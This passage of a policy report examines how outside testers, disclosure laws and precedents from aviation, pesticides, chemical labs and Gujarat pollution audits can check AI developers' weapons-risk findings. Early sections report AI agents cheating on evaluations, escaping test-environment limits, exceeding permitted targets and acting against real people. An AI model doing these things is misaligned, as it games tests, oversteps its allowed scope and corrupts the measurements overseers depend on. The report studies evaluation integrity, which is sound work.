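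The other example is METR's time horizon, an estimate of how long a task can be before an AI agent's predicted chance of success falls to 50%. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and most of the tasks are in software. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

METR's estimate of the horizon is highest if it counts cheated tasks as successes, lowest if it counts them as failures, and in between if it leaves them out. METR had also warned in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks, so the two larger figures are very uncertain even apart from the cheating. Cheating was a smaller but already serious problem for an earlier model, GPT-5.4. OpenAI reported that the model's estimated horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers disqualified the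 successes that came from cheating.

Cheating affects tests of weapons-related skills too. AISI ran 475 cyber tests on each of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all five sometimes broke the rules to reach their goal. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Some models searched the web for answers, which is little evidence of whether they could carry out an attack. Others got around the limits of the test environment, which may be a useful skill for an attacker. Evaluators could therefore miss a real danger if they scored all of these as failures, but they would exaggerate what the models can do by scoring them all as successes.

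A developer's own test can produce a worse result than an outside test. AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs. When OpenAI gave the same model difficult or impossible tasks without its production safeguards, the model went beyond its permitted targets 48% of the time. The tests measured related behaviour under very different conditions, so the difference does not mean that either figure is wrong.

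### What a "third-party test" can mean

Some outsiders review a developer's reasoning and data without rerunning the tests. OpenAI used this approach in 2025 for gpt-oss, its freely downloadable model. OpenAI trained the model further itself to see whether somebody could bring it to the company's High threshold for biology or cyber security, and gave outside assessors records of the test runs and details of its method. The assessors spent several weeks on the review, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

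OpenAI changed its training process after feedback from outside assessors, and published which of their recommendations it adopted and why it rejected others. It argues that few outside bodies have the equipment and skill to repeat such work. This is fair, but the assessors depended on OpenAI's records. If the company had trained the model badly and got a low result, the assessors could have criticised the method but could not have found out how the model would have done with better training.

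For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI also asked specialists to try their own biology scenarios on a version of each model that did not refuse requests. The specialists scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. Their scores are informed opinions about uplift, not measurements of it.

All these exercises can appear in a system card as third-party assessments, alongside tests that an outsider designed and ran. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between assessments that use different methods than the developer's and those that add to the developer's own capacity. Only the first kind gives a second opinion on whether the developer chose the right test. A reviewer who sees an outsider's name still has to find out which kind of work the outsider did and on what subject. For example, three headings in the contents of OpenAI's card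 for GPT-6 Astra list outside evaluations by AISI or Apollo Research, but these concern the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor its reasoning, not weapons.

Developers also influence outside tests through their contracts. Assessors who work for OpenAI sign non-disclosure agreements, and the contract excerpts OpenAI has published require them to get its written approval before publishing anything from the work. The excerpts also treat the contract's terms and the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. It offers to pay all its assessors, some of whom decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

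These terms let OpenAI block an unwelcome finding, although no public evidence shows that it has done so. They have a reasonable purpose, since no company would hand over an unreleased model if the tester could publish whatever it produced. One excerpt exempts non-commercial research on publicly released versions from the confidentiality rules, which helps outsiders test the finished product but not the version without safeguards.

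The company also decides how much of an outsider's work to include in its own documents. In 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside testers' findings in system cards "where possible and relevant" (*Indicator Survey Responses*), and it used almost the same words in a submission for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. OpenAI did not say in either answer who decides what is relevant.

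Government testers have other ways to protect their independence. Before the AI Security Institute (AISI) receives a model, it writes and approves its tests, its scoring rules and a draft of the report, so that neither the results nor the developer's deadline can change the plan. AISI has also asked companies to guarantee that they will not log its tests, because the logs would show them the questions. Even with these protections, it did not think the science was mature enough for an outside test to certify a model as safe.

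### Why these cases cannot give an error rate

The public cases can't show how often developers' weapons findings are wrong, because nobody chose the models, tests or published results at random.

Suppose developers make 100 claims and 10 are wrong. Outsiders check the 20 that look most doubtful and find six errors, a rate of 30%. If four of those errors stay confidential, the public sees two errors in 16 checks, or about 13%. Both figures differ from the true rate of 10%, and nobody outside could work out by how much.

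Outside testers concentrate on the most capable models and on weaknesses they already suspect. Much of what CAISI has published is about Chinese models. The Washington think-tank CNAS (2026) counted five such reports since January 2025. AISI publishes only some of its work.

Some tests never happen, and these are likely to include some of the most dangerous ones. American models can reach AISI late or not at all, as the 2026 access dispute showed. AISI also paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its agents acted against real people, and resumed most of its evaluation work only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In August, after similar incidents at outside testers, OpenAI said it would review its own approach.

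Agreement is also weaker evidence when the outside tester and the developer share questions or methods. OpenAI uses SecureBio's virology questions in its own evaluation, so the two organizations' similar scores for GPT-6 Astra confirm that OpenAI ran the test properly but don't show that the questions measure weapons risk. OpenAI also advises outside testers on how to get the best performance from its models, and asks those who measure capability to try at least one run with Codex, its own coding tool. This probably makes their results more accurate, but their tests could then miss the same things that OpenAI's miss.

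Outside testing can also lead a developer to fix an error before anyone records it. OpenAI changed GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio reported the weak refusals, and released the model 11 days after supplying the updated versions. If SecureBio had described only the final version, its report and OpenAI's would have appeared to agree from the start.

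## Official findings built on company data in aviation, pesticides and chemicals

Governments relied on companies' own tests long before they assessed AI models. Aviation regulators approve airliners largely on the manufacturer's analysis, and pesticide regulators start from studies the applicant paid for. Outsiders have examined some of the resulting findings closely, with much better access than a reader of a system card has. After a large fraud, chemical regulators wrote rules for tracing a result back to the laboratory's records. An experiment in India went further and stopped companies from choosing and paying their own auditors.

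### The Boeing 737 MAX review

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 as a new version of an airliner from 1967. The MAX had engines of a different size in a different position, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep its handling consistent with earlier 737s, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). MCAS is software that moves the horizontal stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, without a command from the pilot.

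A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). Preliminary accident reports indicated that MCAS had activated on both flights.

The FAA then asked a team of foreign and American experts to examine how it had certified the flight control system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is the closest precedent for international reviewers of an AI assessment, because the experts were examining a national finding that rested on a manufacturer's analysis.

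#### How the FAA delegated the work

US law allows the FAA to let a manufacturer's own staff approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf. Boeing's unit for this had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45 people, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's five airliner programmes. Some of those staff were new engineers with little experience of judging whether an aircraft is safe to fly.

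The FAA at first delegated the acceptance of about 40% of the project's certification plans, and it delegated more as the work went on. It initially kept the safety documents related to MCAS but later delegated those too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The review did not object to delegation in principle, which most aviation authorities use.

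The team also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. These employees had to try to solve problems inside Boeing before they involved the FAA's experts. They could contact the FAA directly only to understand one of its documented methods, and they then had to give their unit a summary of the conversation.

#### What the reviewers could see

The Joint Authorities Technical Review had 28 members and an independent chair, Christopher Hart, who had led the US accident investigation board. The members came from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. None of the FAA members had worked on certifying the MAX.

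The team met in person for a total of four weeks, questioned FAA and Boeing staff, and spent two weeks going through compliance documents and data that Boeing held. Members also tried the system in Boeing's engineering simulator. The review therefore went far beyond reading the FAA's conclusions. However, US export controls and the confidentiality rules for accident investigations kept some information from the team. The team also could not see what Boeing had told FAA staff in its briefings on MCAS. It had no maintenance expert, so it reached no conclusions on that part of its task.

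#### What they found about MCAS

The most serious discovery was that Boeing's safety assessment covered an earlier version of the MCAS software requirements than the one used in the certified aircraft. Boeing originally designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds during flight tests because the aircraft behaved unacceptably near a stall. The assessment covered Revision C of the requirements, which had only the high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of anything after Revision C. Boeing saw no need to update the assessment because it had judged high speed to be the critical case.

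Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already used a form of it. The reviewers thought the differences from the tanker's version were important enough that Boeing should have pointed them out to the FAA.

Boeing's safety case also depended on the assumption that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so a mistaken activation would move it by about 1.1 degrees in that time. Boeing did not think this would be hard to overcome. A pilot who took eight seconds would face twice the movement. The team found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind the four seconds, and pointed to a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer to react. Boeing had also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would correct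 the stabiliser each time.

Some of the arithmetic was also questionable. The probability of one hazardous MCAS failure had to be no higher than one in ten million. The safety assessment met this target by multiplying the chance that the system would fail by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its flight range. The system could therefore fail as often as one time in 10,000 and still meet the target. The reviewers said this was not standard industry practice and that the one-in-a-thousand figure was for choosing flight tests. An official who saw only the final probability could not have known how much it depended on that figure.

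The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but Boeing described it in pieces across several documents that went to separate groups at the regulator. The FAA board that assesses pilot training also lacked a full understanding of the system because MCAS was removed from the draft crew manual during certification. The reviewers believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review nevertheless found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules on whether the MAX needed a completely new certificate. Those rules focus on the changed parts of an aircraft and the areas affected by the changes. The sensors that measure the angle at which the wing meets the air were the same as on the previous 737, so they counted as neither changed nor affected. Yet both crashes appear to have involved an interaction between those sensors and MCAS. FAA (2021),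 the agency's later review of the redesigned aircraft, listed the use of a single sensor as its first safety issue.

European and Canadian regulators reviewed Boeing's development process for the MAX before the crashes, and the Europeans recommended that Boeing submit its analysis of combined failures as formal evidence. Boeing kept it as an internal document. The analysis covered only the worst combination of sensor failures, and Boeing did not update it after adding MCAS. A foreign reviewer can therefore ask for the right kind of document and still not get it if the state responsible for the finding does not insist.

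The team made 12 main recommendations, though its members did not have to agree on all of them. It said the FAA should learn early of a manufacturer's design assumptions and later changes, demand evidence for those assumptions, and refuse system descriptions that are scattered across documents. It also said the FAA should have enough experienced engineers that it never delegates work for lack of them.

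#### The MAX review as a model for AI

The reviewers discovered the mismatch between versions because they could compare Boeing's internal analysis with the software the FAA had approved. The same mismatch can easily occur with an AI model, as it did when OpenAI replaced the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio had tested. International reviewers would need a list of every version tested, the version released, and the changes between them.

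Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 5.5 with an earlier model also resembles the way the FAA treated the MAX. Such a comparison can miss the effect of a change on parts that stayed the same. A model that knows no more biology than its predecessor could still be more dangerous if it had better tools for using that knowledge. Reviewers could ask for an assessment of the whole system, including its tools, every few releases.

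The FAA was in a stronger position than most governments are with AI. It had the legal power to do the work itself and chose to delegate it, so the reviewers could recommend that it take some of the work back. A ministry with no testers and no right to access the model could not follow such a recommendation. The FAA also had detailed written safety rules, while AI developers set their own capability thresholds.

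A government seems unlikely to invite this kind of review without a disaster. The FAA did so after two crashes had shown that something was wrong, and Boeing cooperated while its aircraft was grounded. A mistaken finding about weapons risk might never produce such a clear sign. If export controls could restrict what foreign experts saw of an airliner sold around the world, they would probably restrict records of a model's answers about pathogens much more.

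### The copied text in the EU's glyphosate assessment

In March 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified the widely used weedkiller glyphosate as a probable human carcinogen. In the same month, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) declared that it was not carcinogenic. Germany was the rapporteur for the EU's decision on whether to renew glyphosate's approval, so it prepared the assessment that other member states and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) would review. BfR wrote the part on human health.

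BfR worked from a dossier by the Glyphosate Task Force, a group of pesticide companies led by Monsanto. The system is designed to work this way. BfR's *Glyphosate assessment* explains that the manufacturer must carry out prescribed experiments at its own expense and summarise the published research, and that the authorities do not run their own experiments.

#### How much the authority copied

Nine members of the European Parliament, from three political groups, commissioned a study of how far BfR had relied on the companies' wording. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden (2019), in *Detailed Expert Report on Plagiarism and superordinated Copy Paste*, used WCopyfind to compare about 1,600 pages of the German assessment with the companies' dossier. They then read the matching passages and sorted them by whether a reader could tell the text came from the companies. Two outside reviewers checked samples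 of the results.

| Part of the assessment | Authority | Text that matched the dossier | Text wrongly presented as the authority's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' own health studies | BfR | 81.4% | 0% |
| Published health studies | BfR | 72.8% | 50.1% |
| Published environmental studies | German Environment Agency | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Summary and proposed decision | Several German authorities | 11.4% | No separate figure |

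The highest figure is the least troubling because BfR had told readers that it would reproduce the companies' descriptions of their own studies, and it followed each description with a comment in italics. Anyone who had read the introduction could tell who had written what.

For independent published studies, however, BfR copied the companies' judgements and presented them as its own. The companies' dossier included 58 assessments of such studies, with grades on the Klimisch scale, a four-level rating of reliability. BfR copied all 58 with the same grades and remarks. Where the dossier named two Monsanto scientists as the source of a criticism, BfR replaced their names with the heading "Additional comments". BfR also took most of its account of how it had evaluated the literature from the dossier.

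BfR's experts may have read all 58 studies and agreed with the companies every time, but the copying leaves readers with no evidence that anyone checked. If the experts had graded the studies independently and agreed with the companies 95% of the time, they would have matched on all 58 only about once in 20 attempts.

The German Environment Agency, which handled the environmental research, dealt with the same applicants under the same EU procedure. It described its method in its own words, scored each study itself, and presented the companies' approach alongside its own. BfR could therefore have followed the rules without copying the companies' judgements. Such copying was not unusual, however. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden cite an investigation by the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk that found unattributed company text in 15 of 25 EU assessments of other pesticides.

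Weber and Burtscher-Schaden's percentages are more reliable than their accusation that BfR was deliberately deceptive, because text-matching software cannot establish intent. Burtscher-Schaden works for GLOBAL 2000, an environmental campaign group, and had written a book attacking the assessment. But the study's data are public, so anyone who doubts the counts can repeat them.

#### BfR's reply

In 2017, BfR responded to earlier accusations by saying that authorities around the world include passages from applicants' documents after critically reviewing them. It said it had deleted many passages that were false or scientifically invalid, and had replaced or added to interpretations it did not accept. Where the companies had described a study correctly, it saw no reason to rewrite the description.

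This defence is reasonable for copied descriptions of experiments, since rewording a correct account of how many mice ate what dose could only introduce mistakes, but it is weaker for judgements copied without attribution. In 2015 the German epidemiologist Eberhard Greiser accused BfR of falsifying the contents of studies, apparently without realising that the companies had written the passages he was criticising.

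After the 2019 study, BfR said that its independent assessment was in the summary volume, about 90% of which it had written itself. The nine members of parliament called this false in a letter, Noichl (2019). BfR's figure is close to the 88.6% of the volume that did not match the dossier. But several authorities had written the volume, and almost all the copied passages wrongly presented as an authority's own were in BfR's parts. According to the letter, almost 50% of the passage on non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer at the centre of the dispute, was copied. BfR replied a week later in its *Open letter* (2019).

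#### The mouse study

One mouse study is a better test of BfR's checking than any percentage. The companies reported that glyphosate had caused no cancers in the mice. BfR agreed in the version of its report released for public consultation in April 2014, writing that malignant lymphoma had not increased. In fact, the number of mice with the disease rose with the dose, from zero in the untreated group to one, two and five in the treated groups.

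BfR corrected the statement at the end of March 2015, shortly after IARC's classification, but said the increase was not statistically significant. In an addendum five months later, it corrected that claim too and reported a significant increase with dose.

The choice of statistical test can produce this kind of reversal. Suppose each group had 50 mice and the doses were evenly spaced. Comparing only the highest-dose group with the untreated group, five against zero, gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Testing the same counts for a trend across all four groups gives about 0.01, because that test takes into account that the numbers rose step by step.

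According to Weber and Burtscher-Schaden, the companies had not applied the test that international guidelines recommended. BfR acknowledged that it had initially relied on the statistics in the study reports. When it redid the analysis for all the mouse studies, it found eight significant increases in tumours, seven of which it had missed.

BfR did not change its conclusion. It considered the increases and dismissed them as chance results, and it notes that authorities in the United States, Canada, Japan and elsewhere have also concluded that glyphosate should not count as a carcinogen. The copying study shows that the EU's finding was for a time less independent than readers had reason to believe, but it cannot establish whether the finding was wrong.

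#### What peer review caught

The EU process improved the assessment. In the chapters on published studies, BfR added most of its original text after the public consultation. BfR says that EFSA and experts from the member states discussed the report in depth, and that the later addendum, not the original report, became the main basis for EFSA's conclusion on cancer.

But the process did not expose the unattributed copying. The Guardian raised the suspicion in 2015, and campaigners and journalists documented the copying in 2017. EFSA then defended BfR. The head of its pesticides unit told the European Parliament that BfR's comments followed every relevant study, which was true for the companies' studies but not for the published ones. He later said the summary volume contained no copied text, but Weber and Burtscher-Schaden found that 11.4% of it was copied. The mistake about the mice also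 remained in the report until after IARC, which was outside the EU process, published a contrary view. The timing suggests that the disagreement prompted BfR to look again, but does not prove it.

The members of parliament listed changes that the full Parliament had recommended. Noichl said authorities should mark every quotation, assess raw data, and fully justify dismissing any independent study.

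#### Text comparison for AI assessments

International reviewers could compare a national AI assessment with a developer's system card in an afternoon, because most cards are public. They could ask questions where the wording closely matches, but a low match would be poor evidence of independence, since an official can use a chatbot to reword a card in minutes. A ministry that quotes the card openly and adds its own comments, as BfR did with the companies' own studies, should get more credit than one that paraphrases without attribution.

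BfR discovered the tumour trends by applying a different statistical test to data it already had. The equivalent data for an AI uplift trial would be each participant's score, but system cards usually give only averages, so a ministry would have to ask the developer for the scores. Pesticide law gives authorities the original studies and lists the experiments a company must perform, while no list of required experiments exists for AI and weapons.

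### Good Laboratory Practice and the exchange of chemical data

The glyphosate dispute was about how officials used company studies, not whether the test animals existed. American regulators had to ask that more basic question in the 1970s. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, near Chicago, was one of the largest contract laboratories in the United States. Companies paid it to test drugs, pesticides and other chemicals on animals, then sent the results to regulators as evidence of safety.

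In 1976, Adrian Gross, a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration, became suspicious of a rat study from the laboratory and checked its records. He and other investigators found that animals had died and decomposed before anybody examined them, and that the laboratory had reported results for tests it had not done. The final reports looked normal, so an official who read only those could not have discovered the problems. American and Canadian regulators had to review the laboratory's studies and found many invalid. In 1983 a jury convicted three of its former officials of fraud.

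The Food and Drug Administration issued rules called Good Laboratory Practice in 1978. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden describe them as a response to widespread and repeated fraud in industry's safety tests. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its own version in 1981.

#### From a reported number to a raw record

Under Good Laboratory Practice, a laboratory writes a study plan before starting and puts a single study director in charge of the study. Staff record each observation when they make it, with a date and a signature or initials. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original readable and explain the change. A quality assurance team that does not work on the study checks it as it proceeds. The laboratory then archives the plan, the raw data, the specimens and a sample of the chemical.

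A government inspector can use these records to trace a result back to individual animals. Suppose a report states that five mice in the highest dose group had tumours. The inspector finds those five in the table of individual animals and looks up the pathologist's notes and tissue slides for each. Feeding records show whether the mice received the right dose, and the archived sample shows what the chemical was. The inspector also compares the work with the original plan to see whether the laboratory changed its methods. An inspector who checked Industrial Bio-Test's reports this way would have found results for animals that nobody had examined.

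The common rules allowed governments to trust each other's data. A binding 1981 OECD decision, known as Mutual Acceptance of Data, requires member states to accept a chemical safety study from another member if the laboratory followed the OECD's test methods and Good Laboratory Practice. Some non-members, including India, Brazil and South Africa, have joined the system. Nobody has to repeat the same experiment for each country, which saves companies money and reduces the number of animals used in laboratories.

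The states accept the data but draw their own conclusions, so two governments can use the same rat study and regulate the chemical differently. Each state inspects its own laboratories, and teams from other member states periodically evaluate its inspectors, so no government has to inspect every foreign laboratory.

#### What the rules leave open

Compliance with Good Laboratory Practice shows that a laboratory did a study as it reported, but not that the study addressed the right question. An inspector could confirm every tumour count in the glyphosate mouse study without considering whether the companies had chosen the best statistical test. The inspector's approval would also provide no evidence about dangers the study was not designed to detect, such as harm to people who used the chemical alongside other chemicals.

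Regulators can easily mistake compliance with Good Laboratory Practice for scientific quality. On the Klimisch scale, which a scientist at the chemical company BASF developed with colleagues, a study can get the highest score only if it follows Good Laboratory Practice. University researchers rarely follow these rules, because doing so is expensive and the rules exist mainly for regulatory tests. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden report the criticism that only industry studies can therefore get the highest score, however good the independent research is.

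AI evaluations would suit this kind of record-keeping in one respect, because computers can log everything. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% on 322 virology questions. An inspector could trace that score to the mark for each question, then to the model's full answer, the instructions it received and the exact version that produced it. They could also see whether OpenAI set its pass mark before or after seeing the scores. A government could require these records without first deciding which weapons tests are best.

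The inspector would still not know whether answers to 322 troubleshooting questions are a good indication of what a novice could do with a pathogen. Chemical regulators have agreed test methods for this purpose, which the OECD revises as the science changes. AI developers have no equivalent. If governments adopted the record-keeping without agreed methods, they could certify that a company had run a test carefully even though the test itself was poor.

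The records would also be harder to share than slides of mouse tumours, because the transcript of an uplift trial might contain working advice on making a virus. Inspectors would need security clearance, and foreign governments might have to rely on the home state's assurance that the records were complete. Mutual Acceptance of Data already works in much the same way, but AI has no national inspectors whose work other states could evaluate.

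### The audit experiment in Gujarat

Good Laboratory Practice lets a company choose and pay the laboratory that tests its product. In the Indian state of Gujarat, each factory likewise chose and paid a private auditor, who measured its air and water pollution and reported the readings to the state regulator. An auditor known for reporting high pollution could expect to lose customers.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They divided 473 factories at random into two groups. The 240 factories in the control group went on hiring auditors as before. For the other 233, the researchers changed several things at once:

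- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to pay for proper measurements.
- Staff from engineering colleges went back to a random sample of the same chimneys and pipes and took the readings again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat ones.

Auditors in the control group, who worked under the old system, reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air. The repeat readings showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, which suggests that they were choosing numbers that would pass.

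Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked for factories in both groups reported more honestly under the new arrangement than for the factories that hired them, so the problem was not mainly that some auditors were dishonest or badly trained. The factories with the new audits also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

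The researchers introduced random assignment, the fees and the repeat readings together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the effect. A government that copied only the cheapest part might get a much smaller improvement.

AI developers choose most of their outside testers and may pay them, which gives them some of the influence that Gujarat's factories had. A government could instead charge every developer a fee, assign the testers itself and re-run a random sample of their tests, as some proposals for AI auditors suggest. Re-runs would be especially useful for question sets and cyber exercises, which are quick to repeat. They could also reveal a pattern like the one in Gujarat, with an unusual number of results just below a developer's capability threshold.

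Random assignment needs a pool of interchangeable testers. Gujarat had dozens of auditors who could measure chimney smoke, but few organisations can test whether a model can help with biological weapons, and some of them specialise in only one kind of test. Several already work for more than one developer, so even a randomly assigned tester might worry that being harsh on one company would lose it work from the others.

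A second reading was also a good check in Gujarat because the pollution had a true level and a legal limit. Uplift is much harder to measure. Two honest teams could run the same laboratory trial with different novices and get different results, so bonuses for matching results might reward testers for guessing what the others would find. The regulator in Gujarat could send someone to the factory, but a British or Indian tester can repeat a test on a closed American model only if the company, and sometimes the US government, agrees to supply the model.

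## How a reviewer can trace who checked each claim

International reviewers who cannot repeat a company's test may still be able to find out who ran it, on which version of the model, and whether anyone else examined the data. Laws in Europe and the United States now require developers to disclose some of this. But those laws cover only what the developer did, so a government would have to keep its own record of what it checked.

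### What developers must disclose

The EU asks developers for the most detail about outside tests. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary code under which developers send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models. The report includes any available findings from independent outside evaluators. A developer that used no such evaluators has to give a reason, such as being unable to find a qualified one.

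The code helps developers comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also had powers to request information, demand access to models and recall them. The Act does not require the Commission to publish its requests or the answers, so reviewers would have to ask whether it had used these powers on a particular model.

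Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that California requires developers to publish information that the EU requires them to give to regulators. The state's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building (SB 53)*. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. When such a company releases a new model or substantially modifies an existing one, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can do so in a system card, according to the unofficial text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

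New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the reports it requires as identical to California's. Illinois followed in July with SB 315. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the same summaries in a machine-readable format, to make developers' claims about their models easier to verify.

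| Rules | Start date | What developers disclose about outside evaluators | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code and AI Act | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Any available reports, or the reason for using no evaluators | The AI Office |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | The extent of their involvement | The public |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The extent of their involvement | The public |
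| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 | The extent of their involvement, plus an annual audit | The public, with redactions |

None of the three state laws specifies how much detail "extent" requires. A developer could probably comply by naming its outside testers and summarising their work in a sentence or two. But a reviewer needs to know which tester examined which claim, because some, such as METR in its work on Claude Opus 5.5, do not test for weapons risks.

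Illinois requires an annual audit that has no equivalent in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, but the developer can insist that the auditor read them at the developer's premises and take no notes. The audit report must describe the auditor's method and the kind of information it reviewed, and list any conflicts of interest. The developer pays the auditor but cannot make the payment depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report with redactions.

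The auditor has to judge whether the developer has complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own safety framework. The law does not require the auditor to rerun any of the developer's tests. A company could therefore pass the audit with a poor biology test, as long as it had promised that test and carried it out. A ministry that cited the audit as confirmation of a weapons finding would be misusing it.

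Legislators in California and New York considered requiring audits but dropped the requirement. A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required them from 2030, a delay meant to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act also included an audit, but the final version did not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California's law has no strong requirement for outside verification. It quotes a report on AI policy written for California's governor, which warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and cited the tobacco industry's distortion of evidence.

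All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. In New York and Illinois, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be fined. The ban gives developers a reason not to invent results, but it would do little to catch a company that honestly misjudged its model.

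### Whether governments can share these records abroad

Foreign reviewers can read anything developers publish, but none of these laws clearly allows a government to give the confidential records to an international panel.

Article 78 of the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed a confidentiality arrangement. An international expert panel would probably not count as a regulator, so it might need its own arrangement. Officials would still have to protect trade secrets, national security interests and classified information, as the European Commission's *Recital 167* sets out.

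In the American states, the main confidential records are summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. Large developers must send these summaries to state officials every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summaries may be the only official record of the risks from a model that the company has not released.

California limits access to these summaries to officials with a specific need to know. Its list of who may receive reports of serious incidents includes the federal government but no foreign body. Illinois has similar rules, but New York is more flexible. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the state pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities". It does not define that phrase, so it is unclear whether foreign governments are included. Even if they are, an international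 panel might not qualify.

These limits could also affect the United States' own assessment. Federal officials would write it, but they could find it easier to get the internal-use summaries from New York than from California. The developer could give reviewers its own copy of the summaries unless export controls prevented that.

### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026, AI companies promised more outside scrutiny than most of these laws require. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working within a developer. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press.

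Embedded evaluators could see far more than the readers of a system card, including tests the company decided not to publish. How useful they would be to international reviewers depends on who chooses and pays them, whether they can publish without the company's approval, and whether they examine weapons risk. An external auditor might check only a company's internal controls and not its biology tests.

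Outside bodies tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 before its November release. But outsiders had also tested earlier models, so this testing does not show that Anthropic has brought in embedded evaluators. A national assessment should count an embedded evaluator as a check only if it can name the evaluator and the claim they examined.

### The STREAM standard for chemical and biological tests

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for what a developer should report about a test of a model's chemical or biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies in developing it. The first version covers benchmarks, which are scored sets of questions or tasks, and gives only preliminary guidance on uplift trials.

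STREAM is a checklist in six parts:

- **Threat:** which dangerous ability the test relates to, what result would show that the model has or lacks it, and an example question with an answer.
- **Construction and scoring:** how many questions there are and of what type, who or what graded the answers, and how well the graders agreed.
- **Model:** the exact version, the safeguards that were on, and how the testers tried to get the best performance.
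- **Results:** typical or best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- **Comparison:** which people took the same test and how they did, or why the developer did not use a human comparison.
- **Interpretation:** what the developer concludes, what would prove it wrong, how the developer expects future models to do, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed.

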